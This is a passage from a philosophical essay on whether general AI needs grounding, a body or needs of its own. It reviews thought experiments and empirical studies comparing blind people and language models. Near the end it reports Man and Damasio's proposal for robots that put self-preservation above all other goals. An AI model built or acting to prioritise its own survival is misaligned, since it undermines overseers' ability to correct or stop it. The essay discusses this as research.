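| Scientific theories | In structural terms, with little evidence | In structural terms, with evidence from testimony |
| Obama, water | Only by description | Yes, through other people's words |
| Red, painful, loud | Not fully | Not fully, though it can use the words knowledgeably |
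| Walking, dancing | Only in theory | Only in theory |
| Space | Mathematically, but arguably not as we perceive it | Much the same |

The entries that stop short of a full grasp resemble the case of Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In Jackson (1986), *What Mary Didn't Know*, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about the world from black-and-white books and television. She knows what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. Then she leaves the room and sees one. Jackson thought she would learn what it is like to see red, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later rejected the argument, but philosophers still disagree about where it goes wrong.

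The question for AGI is whether Mary was any less *intelligent* before she left the room. The answer depends partly on what she gains by leaving, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* sets out the main views. On one view, she gains only acquaintance with red, as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city by visiting it, even if they had already read enough about it to give directions. If so, she was just as intelligent before she left.

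David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argue instead that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red. Being able to recognise red makes some tasks easier, such as sorting tomatoes by eye. But she may need less practice than one would expect. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines someone trying to trick her with a blue banana. Mary could scan her own brain, see that it was in the state that blue things produce, and spot the trick. A text-only machine is worse off than Mary because it has no visual input. A camera would give it the input it needs to sort tomatoes, whether or not it experienced red.

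Jackson himself thought that Mary gains factual knowledge about other people's experiences. Even if he was right, she had been ignorant rather than unintelligent. He insisted that more logical skill would not have let her work out the missing facts, and that nobody needs a colour television to learn physics. Chalmers goes further, and suggests that an ideal reasoner in Mary's position might leave the room unable to answer any new questions, and might only answer the old ones faster.

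These gaps therefore look like gaps in acquaintance, or in sensory input that a machine could receive. People born blind are generally intelligent even if they don't fully grasp every concept that sighted people do, so general intelligence doesn't require a full grasp of every human concept. Mary's case is a limited guide to real systems, though, because she knows every physical fact and no real system does. Experiments are needed to find out how much a machine can learn about the sensory world from ordinary text.

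### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) accept that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings that depend on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as having a spatial presence in the physical world. They define an intelligent system as one that has motivation, can predict, understands causes, and can learn from experience. They chose these four properties to cover five established definitions of intelligence.

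They argue that only prediction can do without grounding, since a language model can predict text from the statistics of text alone. Motivation needs grounding because a system with a goal has to rank some situations above others, and correlations between symbols do not provide a ranking. To understand causes, a system has to act in an environment with consistent rules and see what changes. To learn from experience, it needs some outside indication of whether things have got better or worse. But a digital environment can supply all of this. Programs without a body have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any human.

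Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that works on the internet, writes its own tools and stores its memory in files. A human partner gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, and does more of whatever pays best. The partner can transfer money or get past a website's bot check on request, but the model has to come up with all the ideas. AI agents already do much of this, including writing software, browsing the web and making purchases.

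What the argument proves depends on the definition of intelligence. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system without a body can have all four, then intelligence does not require a body. But to show that intelligence requires *grounding*, Ma and Narayanan must also show that at least one of the three grounded properties is necessary. They say that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but a pure thinker that proved theorems would be doing more than predicting. Chalmers would count it as a thinker, but whether it was intelligent in Ma and Narayanan's sense would depend on whether it had goals and could learn from its own attempts.

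Their notion of grounding is also much weaker than Harnad's. He wanted the word "horse" linked to what horses look like, whereas by their standard the rules of chess are enough to ground a chess program. Someone could therefore accept their conclusion and still think a machine needs senses to know what it is talking about.

### The reply from embodiment

A defender of embodiment can point out that the internet agent relies on other people's bodies. Its partner handles the identity checks, and people who see, eat and move about wrote the text it learned from. Harnad describes grounding through words as parasitic on grounding through the senses. This is true, but it shows only that somebody needs a body. Most people can reason about the surface of Mars, even though their knowledge of it depends on instruments they have never used.

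*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes that general intelligence requires embodiment, partly because every agent agreed to be intelligent has a body. But those agents all evolved, and evolution had no way to produce an intelligence without a body. Pothos and Widdows think embodiment is essential to *human* intelligence, but argue that the general concept of intelligence should allow for agents with different bodies or none. *NeuroAI and Beyond* also suggests that embodiment may be how AI can move from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. But a simulated general intelligence that could do every intellectual task people can would already be an AGI.

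The best reply to Ma and Narayanan is that their definition of intelligence leaves out part of what people can do. They define intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, which may be digital, and conclude that a system can be intelligent without physical intuition. By this standard, an agent could be fully intelligent even if it couldn't tell whether a stack of plates was about to fall. But it would not be an AGI, because making such judgments is part of the range of human abilities. Better causal reasoning in software would not necessarily help. Bakshi treats causal reasoning and embodiment as separate requirements, so progress on causal reasoning would not settle what a body contributes.

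Ma and Narayanan also argue that a machine could learn physical intuition without a body. Programs have learned some basic physics, including gravity, from visual data. The discreteness of digital data is no obstacle in principle, because a signal with no frequency above *f* can be reconstructed exactly from samples taken more than 2*f* times a second. This is why a digital recording can capture everything a listener could hear. But Ma and Narayanan concede that learning physical intuition this way would be extremely inefficient, and that having a body may be the only practical way to learn it. They also expect AI to arise first in systems with bodies.

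That concession grants defenders of embodiment a good deal, but it concerns what is practical. A system that only watches can learn that plates fall, and perhaps how a potter shapes clay, but it may need hands to find out whether it could shape clay itself. If AGI has to include skills like that, it needs a body of some kind, and engineers can build one. Harnad himself proposed a stricter version of the Turing test for robots, in which a machine has to match people in what it does with objects as well as in what it says about them.

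## What can be learned about the sensory world from words alone

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a person born blind understand colour. He suggested that such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but still think "yellow" was the name of their texture. A language model trained only on text seems to be at an even greater disadvantage, since it has no sense of touch either. Psychologists have since tested what people born blind know about how things look, and researchers have recently asked language models similar questions.

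### What people born blind know

Blind people know more about colour than Locke thought. In 1978 the psychologist G. S. Marmor found that people born blind judge which colours are alike much as sighted people do. They know, for example, that orange is closer to yellow than to green (reviewed in Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*). In a 1980s study, a blind four-year-old called Kelli already understood that only eyes can detect colour.

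Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, investigated how blind people come by such knowledge. They gave 20 adults who were born blind and 20 sighted adults cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, they worked out what share of each group had put the two in the same pile. They then checked whether the two groups ranked the pairs in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

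*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. This version assumes no ties. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If two people's rankings of five animals by size differ only in the order of two adjacent animals, *ρ* is 0.9.

The correlation between the blind and sighted groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, which the blind participants knew least about. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, because colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants described their colour piles in a word or two and mostly used the same words, while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied.

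Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that crows are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, knows a good deal about how a crow looks. The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. Half of them wrongly said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, and most of the sighted group said "skin". Inference works badly for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

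Colour is easier to infer when it has a purpose. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would probably have. Bright colours are useful for half of the objects, such as fairy-tale books, but not for the rest, such as instruction manuals. The average correlation with a sighted reference group's estimates was 0.59 for individual blind participants and 0.72 for individual sighted ones. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention, while a sighted one recalled the fairy-tale books at home.

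Blind and sighted people's concepts still differ in some details. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that blind people list fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people do. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) reports that the two groups differ more in their judgments of how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than in their judgments about places. Blind people are an imperfect guide to language models, though, because they can hear, smell and move about, while a model that has only text has no senses. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that people can also learn shape and size by touch instead of sight.

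### Models' ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with people on about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for seven qualities not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions of five body parts. For example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling and by moving the torso.

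People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues used how well people agreed with each other as their standard. For each model and quality, they tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no shortfall.

| Qualities rated | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
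| Non-sensory | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 2 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because a learner needs to move to understand movement. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM. To see whether the images helped, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 qualities is related to vision in the human ratings. For example, ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine are closely related to vision, while ratings of taste are hardly related at all. The more visual a quality was, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. This relation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in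 Gemini's improvement on PaLM. But GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies disclose little about how they trained their models.

Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 was trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues gave their task about colours to a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which they describe as trained only on text. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. If Xu and colleagues are right that GPT-4 had also trained on images, this result is weaker evidence about what can be learned from text alone.

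### Newer models

The GPT ratings in the study by Xu and colleagues date from May and June 2023. A later check with DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, gave results similar to GPT-4's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including much newer ones, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings. The paper puts the highest score one could expect at about 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best model was either fairly close to the human ceiling or practically at it.

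The six leading models scored between 0.84 and 0.89 on colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form and sound. The sensory shortfall of 2023 had largely disappeared, at least on this set of words. The motor shortfall remained, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12 on the one quality that concerned movement.

The same data cast doubt on whether the sensory improvement came from images. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which were trained on text, the version with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of −0.16 with people's responses on the sensory qualities, but the version with 70 billion reached 0.73. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models of the same size, the text version scored 0.81 and the version that also handles images scored 0.30. Larger models did not do consistently better on movement.

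Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested the value of images more directly. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that anyone with a body should find easy. One asks whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions contain no pictures, so text-only models can answer them too. People got 86% right and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69%. Yang and colleagues could compare four image-trained models with the text models they were built on. The image-trained models scored only 2.3 percentage points higher on average.

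Nearly all the models did worse on questions about vision than on those about the other senses. A small Llama model got 71% of the non-visual questions right but only 38% of the visual ones, while people did almost equally well on both. If the main problem were the lack of a sense, one would expect the opposite, because some of the models had trained on images and none had smelled or tasted anything. The models had particular trouble with spatial reasoning, such as working out which way a 7 faces after someone rotates it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

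### What comes to mind

In a rating task, the question specifies the relevant sense. Chlapanis and colleagues also tried a freer task, asking each model for four properties or situations that each of 293 abstract nouns brings to mind. Someone who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and word association. They then checked whether models and people drew on the same categories for the same words.

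No model's answers had a correlation above about 0.37 with the human answers, against a human ceiling of 0.97. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave much the same result against a ceiling of 0.91. The models produced more word associations and fewer references to inner states than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Models from different companies also resembled each other more than they resembled people.

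The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the ceiling measures how well the averaged answers of one group of people match those of another, and a single person would fall short of it too. The task also seems unlikely to measure anything close to intelligence, since a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters scored 0.31 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable, scored 0.26. The result does show that models can give correct information when asked and still not use it unprompted. People can do this too. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which blind participants who knew that bananas are yellow still gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging which things were alike.

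Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much closer match in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* by looking at how a model arranges its concepts. They gave the text model Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It got 80% right after seeing one worked example and 89% after seeing 24. They then used the model's internal states to predict which of three pictured objects people had picked as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for an older method based on word statistics. People disagree about many of these choices, so no method could get them all right. A model can therefore learn from text roughly which things people find alike, even if the first associations it produces differ from theirs.

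A model may also know more than its ratings suggest. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 others. The match between the model's arrangement of the test words and the human one rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The training had included no ratings of the test words, so the model must have relied on what it already knew about them. It had apparently needed to learn how to turn that knowledge into ratings. But training on multiple-choice questions about the senses helped much less, which suggests that the model had learned a particular task rather than gained a better general grasp of the senses.

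### What a rating can show

Blind people can also do the rating task. Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, to rate 100 Dutch nouns from 0 to 5 for each of six senses. The average rating for vision was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, a difference that could be due to chance. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch, averaging 3.35 compared with 2.74 in the sighted group.

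Speed and colleagues asked how far *people* experience each thing by seeing it, because they assumed that blind participants would answer 0 if asked about themselves. Xu and colleagues changed their wording to ask about "human beings" because their models kept replying that they had no body. With either wording, the task measures knowledge of human experience, so a high score doesn't show that a person or a machine has had the experience.

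A low score is just as hard to interpret. The blind group's ratings for touch differed from the sighted group's, probably because of how much blind people use their hands to explore things, and nobody would call this a failure of intelligence. Ratings measure how closely a model resembles the average person, not what it can do. A model could match people's ratings of how much cycling involves the legs and still be unable to control a bicycle. Tests with right answers, like Yang and colleagues' test, are more relevant, because someone who can't tell where their elbows are will make mistakes in practice.

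### Experience at second hand

One explanation for these results is that text gives a model indirect access to human experience, because what people write depends partly on what they have sensed. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024) found enough of this information in text to predict how people judge colours, sounds and other sensations. The information also reflects the writers' habits. When the researchers gave GPT-4 numerical codes for colours, it divided the same codes into different categories in Russian and in English.

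On this view, the gap between models and people is one of degree, and a model trained on more text should get more facts right. The evidence on colour supports this. Only half of the blind participants in one study said that polar bears are white. According to Hauptman and colleagues, GPT-4 readily answers that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink, while some smaller models answer that bananas are green, because people are more likely to mention a banana's colour when it is unusual. Blind people can't read billions of pages, so they have to infer what they have not heard, whereas a large model's training text probably includes the fact somewhere.

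Alternatively, something may stay missing however much text a model reads. Kim and colleagues note that words divide up what people perceive as continuous. A cherry and a raspberry are both "red", though nobody who has seen them would confuse the two shades. More sentences calling them red would not convey the difference between the shades. But writing can also include measurements, and a digital photograph is a long list of numbers, so what is missing depends on what people write down. They write a great deal about colour and much less about how to shift their weight on a ladder, which may be why models' sensory ratings have improved so much while their motor ratings have not.

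Even where text contains information about the sensory world, it is a very inefficient way to learn it. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text, whereas a child learns what a flower is from a few flowers and some conversation.

The evidence favours a difference of degree between what can be learned about the senses from words and what can be learned from experience. Text does not supply knowledge of what it is like to see red, and it may also leave out a good deal about movement. The gap about movement could matter for AGI if it leads to mistakes in physical tasks. But it would be a limit on learning from text, and a machine can also have cameras and motion sensors.

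## Whether intelligence needs a living body with needs of its own

Cameras and motion sensors can tell a machine about its surroundings, but they don't give it any reason to care about them. An animal has such a reason, because it will die if it can't find food or fails to notice a predator. Some biologists and philosophers think that intelligence grows out of this predicament, and that a system with nothing at stake can only imitate it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

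1. General intelligence requires deciding what matters.
2. Things matter only to a system that has to keep itself alive.
3. Computer programs do not keep themselves alive.
4. So computer programs cannot have general intelligence.

The experience at issue here is having needs. A robot with excellent senses and a nimble body would still have no needs if nothing that happened could be good or bad for it.

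### How living things keep going

Homeostasis is the process of keeping a body's internal states within the range it needs to live. Human body temperature, for example, normally stays between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C because people sweat when too hot and shiver when too cold. A thermostat also regulates temperature, but unlike an organism, it does not depend on the conditions it regulates and comes to no harm if the house goes cold.

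In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production", to describe how a living thing continually produces its own parts. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. Proteins work only if they fold into the right shape, which requires the right chemical conditions inside the cell. The cell maintains those conditions by moving nutrients in and waste out through its membrane, and the membrane and its pumps are made of molecules that the metabolism produced. If any of these processes stops for long, so do the others, and the cell dies.

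Jaeger calls staying alive a cell's intrinsic goal because nobody gave the cell that goal. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf, even though it has no thoughts. But a program's goals always come from outside. Engineers train a language model to predict text, and the model cannot choose a different goal. Jaeger concludes that programs only mimic agency, and that they cannot have general intelligence without real agency.

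Jaeger describes two further differences between organisms and programs. In a cell, genes carry the code for the enzymes that read and copy genes, so the "software" and the "hardware" make each other. Computer engineers keep the two apart, and anyone can store a program, delete it and reload it without affecting how well it works. Programs also operate in a small world of well-defined data, while organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading and most problems are not clearly stated. To solve a problem there, an organism first has to work out what is relevant. Jaeger argues that a program could do this only by searching a well-defined set of possibilities, and that defining the set would already require knowing what is relevant.

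Part of Jaeger's conclusion follows from his definition. He lists seven characteristics of general intelligence, including setting and adjusting one's own goals. A program that cannot do this lacks general intelligence in his sense, whatever else it can do. To show that it also falls short of AGI, he has to name intellectual tasks at which it would fail.

He tries to do so with the idea of the large world, but later evidence counts against him. He wrote that purely formal systems contain no double meanings and cannot deal with ambiguous problems, but current chatbots can explain most puns and will often ask what a vague request means. His regress resembles the one Dreyfus described, and neural networks avoid both by learning from examples.

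### The engine block and the coconut

In an earlier paper, *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman tried to identify something that organisms can do and no algorithm can. They start from the idea of an affordance, an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with goals, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. They argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, as people do when they plug a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.

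Their main example is an engine block. It usually helps propel a car, but it can also serve as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinders can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, because they depend on what people want and what else is available. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since a good paperweight isn't necessarily good at cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues hold that an algorithm can only combine and draw conclusions from the categories it started with, and they infer that it can never find a new use for an object.

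Roli and colleagues apply the argument to a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. It might also discover that it can push the block to the left. They ask how the robot could determine that only the first discovery is useful. Opening the coconut may take several steps, and the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one, so they think it could succeed only by luck.

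They grant that the robot could work out the answer if it already knew that coconuts are breakable and that hard, sharp corners break such things, but they say this would not count as discovering a new use. By that standard, few people have ever discovered one. Someone who cracks a coconut on an engine block for the first time already knows that hard edges break shells, and applies this knowledge to an unfamiliar object. The robot would be doing the same thing, so its idea should count as new if the person's does.

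Nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, but that doesn't show that an algorithm cannot find them. A short program that printed every possible string of letters, starting with the shortest, would eventually print every use that anyone could describe in words. The hard part is recognising a good use among the nonsense. Brute force may take far too long, but knowing how objects behave shortens the search for both robots and people.

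Programs have found uses for objects that their designers did not foresee. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek by trial and reward. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not known the simulation allowed. Roli and colleagues would reply that the trick was implicit in the simulation's rules, but cracking a coconut on an engine block is implicit in the laws of physics in the same way.

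Chatbots also do well at suggesting uses for objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. The chatbots' training data probably included many such lists, and suggesting a use is easier than carrying it out, so this is weaker evidence about how a robot would do in an unfamiliar workshop.

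*Emergence of Organisms* describes robots sweeping a floor where bumps tend to lie near the charging sockets. One robot hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it can reach a socket faster. Nobody listed this use of a dent in advance, but a robot that recorded how long each route took and repeated the quick ones would learn to exploit its dent without any concept of a dent.

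Roli and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, that some behaviour of organisms is not computable. If so, no computer could fully simulate an organism, which would contradict the physical principle behind the argument from brain simulation. That principle is unproved, but they do not identify any physical process in an organism that violates it. They cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no formal model can capture everything an organism might do, but they acknowledge that other researchers have modelled Rosen's diagram of a living system with ordinary programming methods.

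They also claim that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that its internal history contributes nothing. A LessWrong commenter objects in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* that a language model's weights are such a history, since they record the effects of its training.

### What matters, and to whom

The word "matters" has two meanings in the four-step argument. In the first premise, deciding what matters means picking out what is relevant to a task. In the second, something matters to a system if it is good or bad for that system. A defence lawyer has to decide which facts matter to a client's case, even though the verdict may not affect the lawyer's own life. The argument works only if the ability to pick out what is relevant depends on having something at stake.

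People often pursue goals that other people set. In Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, Luka Zurkic argues that AI loses its purpose without human guidance, because it has no need of its own to make it act. Andreas Matthias replies that the same is true of soldiers, police officers and most employees while they are following instructions. Zurkic could answer that soldiers have needs, and obey partly for pay or safety. That explains why they obey, but it doesn't show that someone without such reasons would be worse at a task such as reading a map.

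Ma and Narayanan, who deny that intelligence needs a body, treat survival as one difficult, long-term goal among others. They think that animals became intelligent because staying alive in a changing world is hard, and that pursuing another sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also produce intelligence. They count the ability to create new goals as a human property rather than a requirement of intelligence, so an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. They may overstate how much intelligence survival requires, since bacteria have survived for billions of years with very little. But the example of bacteria supports their main point, because it suggests that the difficulty of the problems matters more than whether the solver's life depends on them.

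Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts most of Jaeger's biology but rejects his conclusion. Heylighen agrees that values began with autopoiesis. An organism needs some way to reject bad options before they kill it, and the psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Evolution produced an enormous number of these selectors, from pain and thirst to a sense of fairness, and they direct attention to what is relevant.

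A language model has no such origin. Heylighen calls it *allopoietic*, because it produces something other than itself, and *allotelic*, because its goals come from someone else. If the electricity failed, the model would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to restart it. Heylighen still calls language models remarkably intelligent, and he thinks they have learned from people what is relevant.

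Heylighen explains this with the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without checking everything. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a 60-turn game could go in about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, ways. A 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. No computer could examine them all. A language model avoids the problem by choosing a plausible next word, and what is plausible depends on what human writers found true, useful or decent. In his view, intelligence requires values, but a system can borrow them from humans.

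This claim is stronger than the reply to Jaeger requires. Heylighen rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. One can leave that dispute open and still accept that how well a system pursues a goal need not depend on where the goal came from. A chess program, for example, plays no worse because its goal of winning came from its designers rather than from evolution.

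Having goals of one's own therefore looks like a different property from being intelligent. A bacterium has its own goals but almost no intelligence, while a language model may be quite intelligent without having any goals of its own. The two properties overlap when choosing a goal takes intelligence, as when a scientist decides which question is worth years of work. A machine given a broad enough instruction can attempt this too, but it may do it badly. Heylighen cites early results in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. He also thinks that values learned from text are less persistent than bodily ones.

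### Feeling and deciding

The neurologist Antonio Damasio offered evidence that people decide badly when they lose much of their ability to feel emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994) he described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost tissue at the front of his brain when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He lost his job and then his savings, and spoke about it with hardly any emotion. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour weighing two dates for his next appointment.

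Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option, the body partly re-creates how it felt when something similar turned out well or badly. This feeling, such as a tightening of the stomach, marks the option as good or bad, so the person can drop many options without reasoning about them. On this hypothesis, Elliot could still reason but had lost these markers.

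Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues tested such patients with a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards bring penalties of $1,250, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, but every ten cards bring penalties of $250, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the decks with smaller payments, while patients with damage like Elliot's kept returning to the losing decks. In a later experiment, healthy players, unlike the patients, began to sweat slightly before choosing from a losing deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

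Later experiments weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail during the game and found that those who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, so they may not have needed an unconscious bodily signal. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks start with winning cards, so players learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, the patients did about as well as healthy people, which suggests that their problem in the original game may have been giving up a preference. People with severe spinal injuries, whose brains receive much less feedback from the body, play normally. Damasio can reply that some signals reach the brain by other routes and that the brain can simulate a bodily feeling, but this makes the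 hypothesis harder to test.

Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine could mark its options in another way. A simple program can play the game by keeping an estimate *V* of what each deck is worth and updating it after each card:

*V* ← *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

Here *r* is the amount just won or lost, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the estimate changes. The estimates move towards −$25 a card for the bad decks and +$25 for the good ones. If the program usually picks the deck with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, it will learn to favour the good decks. The number *V* serves the same function as the feeling. Someone had to specify that money is good, but the experimenters also told their human players this.

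Elliot's case does give one reason to doubt hasty claims of AGI. He passed intelligence tests but could not run his life, so the tests left out some of what intelligent people do. A machine that passed the same tests might also be unable to do those things.

### Smith-Ruiu's argument from wishes

Justin Smith-Ruiu gives feelings an even larger role. He writes in The Hinternet that "Human beings do not wish to perform intellectual tasks." In his view, they do intellectual work to become famous, find a lover or prove a cruel stepfather wrong. His example is Aaryan Shukla, a boy who won a world competition for adding four-digit numbers at speed. Shukla was full of nerves and joy, and Smith-Ruiu thinks the boy's hormones contributed at least as much to his performance as his neurons did.

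This is a plausible account of why the boy adds numbers and why he practised enough to win. It doesn't explain how he gets the right total, and a pocket calculator gets the same total without wanting anything. Smith-Ruiu comes close to granting this when he says that once people speak of purely intellectual tasks, they have already separated those tasks from the human beings who thought of doing them. He regards this as a reason to reject the AI industry's picture of human life, and he may be right. But AGI is about the tasks, so his argument bears more on what a machine would lack as a companion or fellow citizen than on what it could not work out.

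### Machines with something to lose

The third premise, that programs do not keep themselves alive, is true of today's programs, but engineers might build machines that have to. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, complain that researchers who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leave open whose goals they mean. They propose robots that put self-preservation above all other goals and regulate their own internal states as organisms do. They look to soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials, and expect such machines to cope better across a range of environments.

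Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a small version of the idea. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each error. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. After every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit. It first tested this on a copy of itself, using recent images, and ingested the digit only if the copy then did better. A network that misread a digit could therefore damage its own ability to learn.

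The researchers then swapped labels during training, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. The vulnerable network did slightly worse than an ordinary one with a fixed learning rate when there were no swaps. With a swap every 100 images, the ordinary network's performance fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable one kept learning.

The result shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world keeps changing, but it doesn't show that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues compared their network only with networks whose learning rate was fixed or varied at random, not with standard methods for adjusting the rate. A program that tried a higher and a lower rate every 100 images, without ingesting any digits, might have done just as well.

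*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent that has to satisfy three competing needs to "survive". Solms and colleagues argue that an organism cannot add its needs together. In a burning building, someone who is overheating and suffocating cannot make up for the lack of air by cooling down. The agent therefore tracks each need separately and decides which to deal with first, given what it expects to find. Solms and colleagues contrast the agent with a language model, whose false statements have no consequences for its survival.

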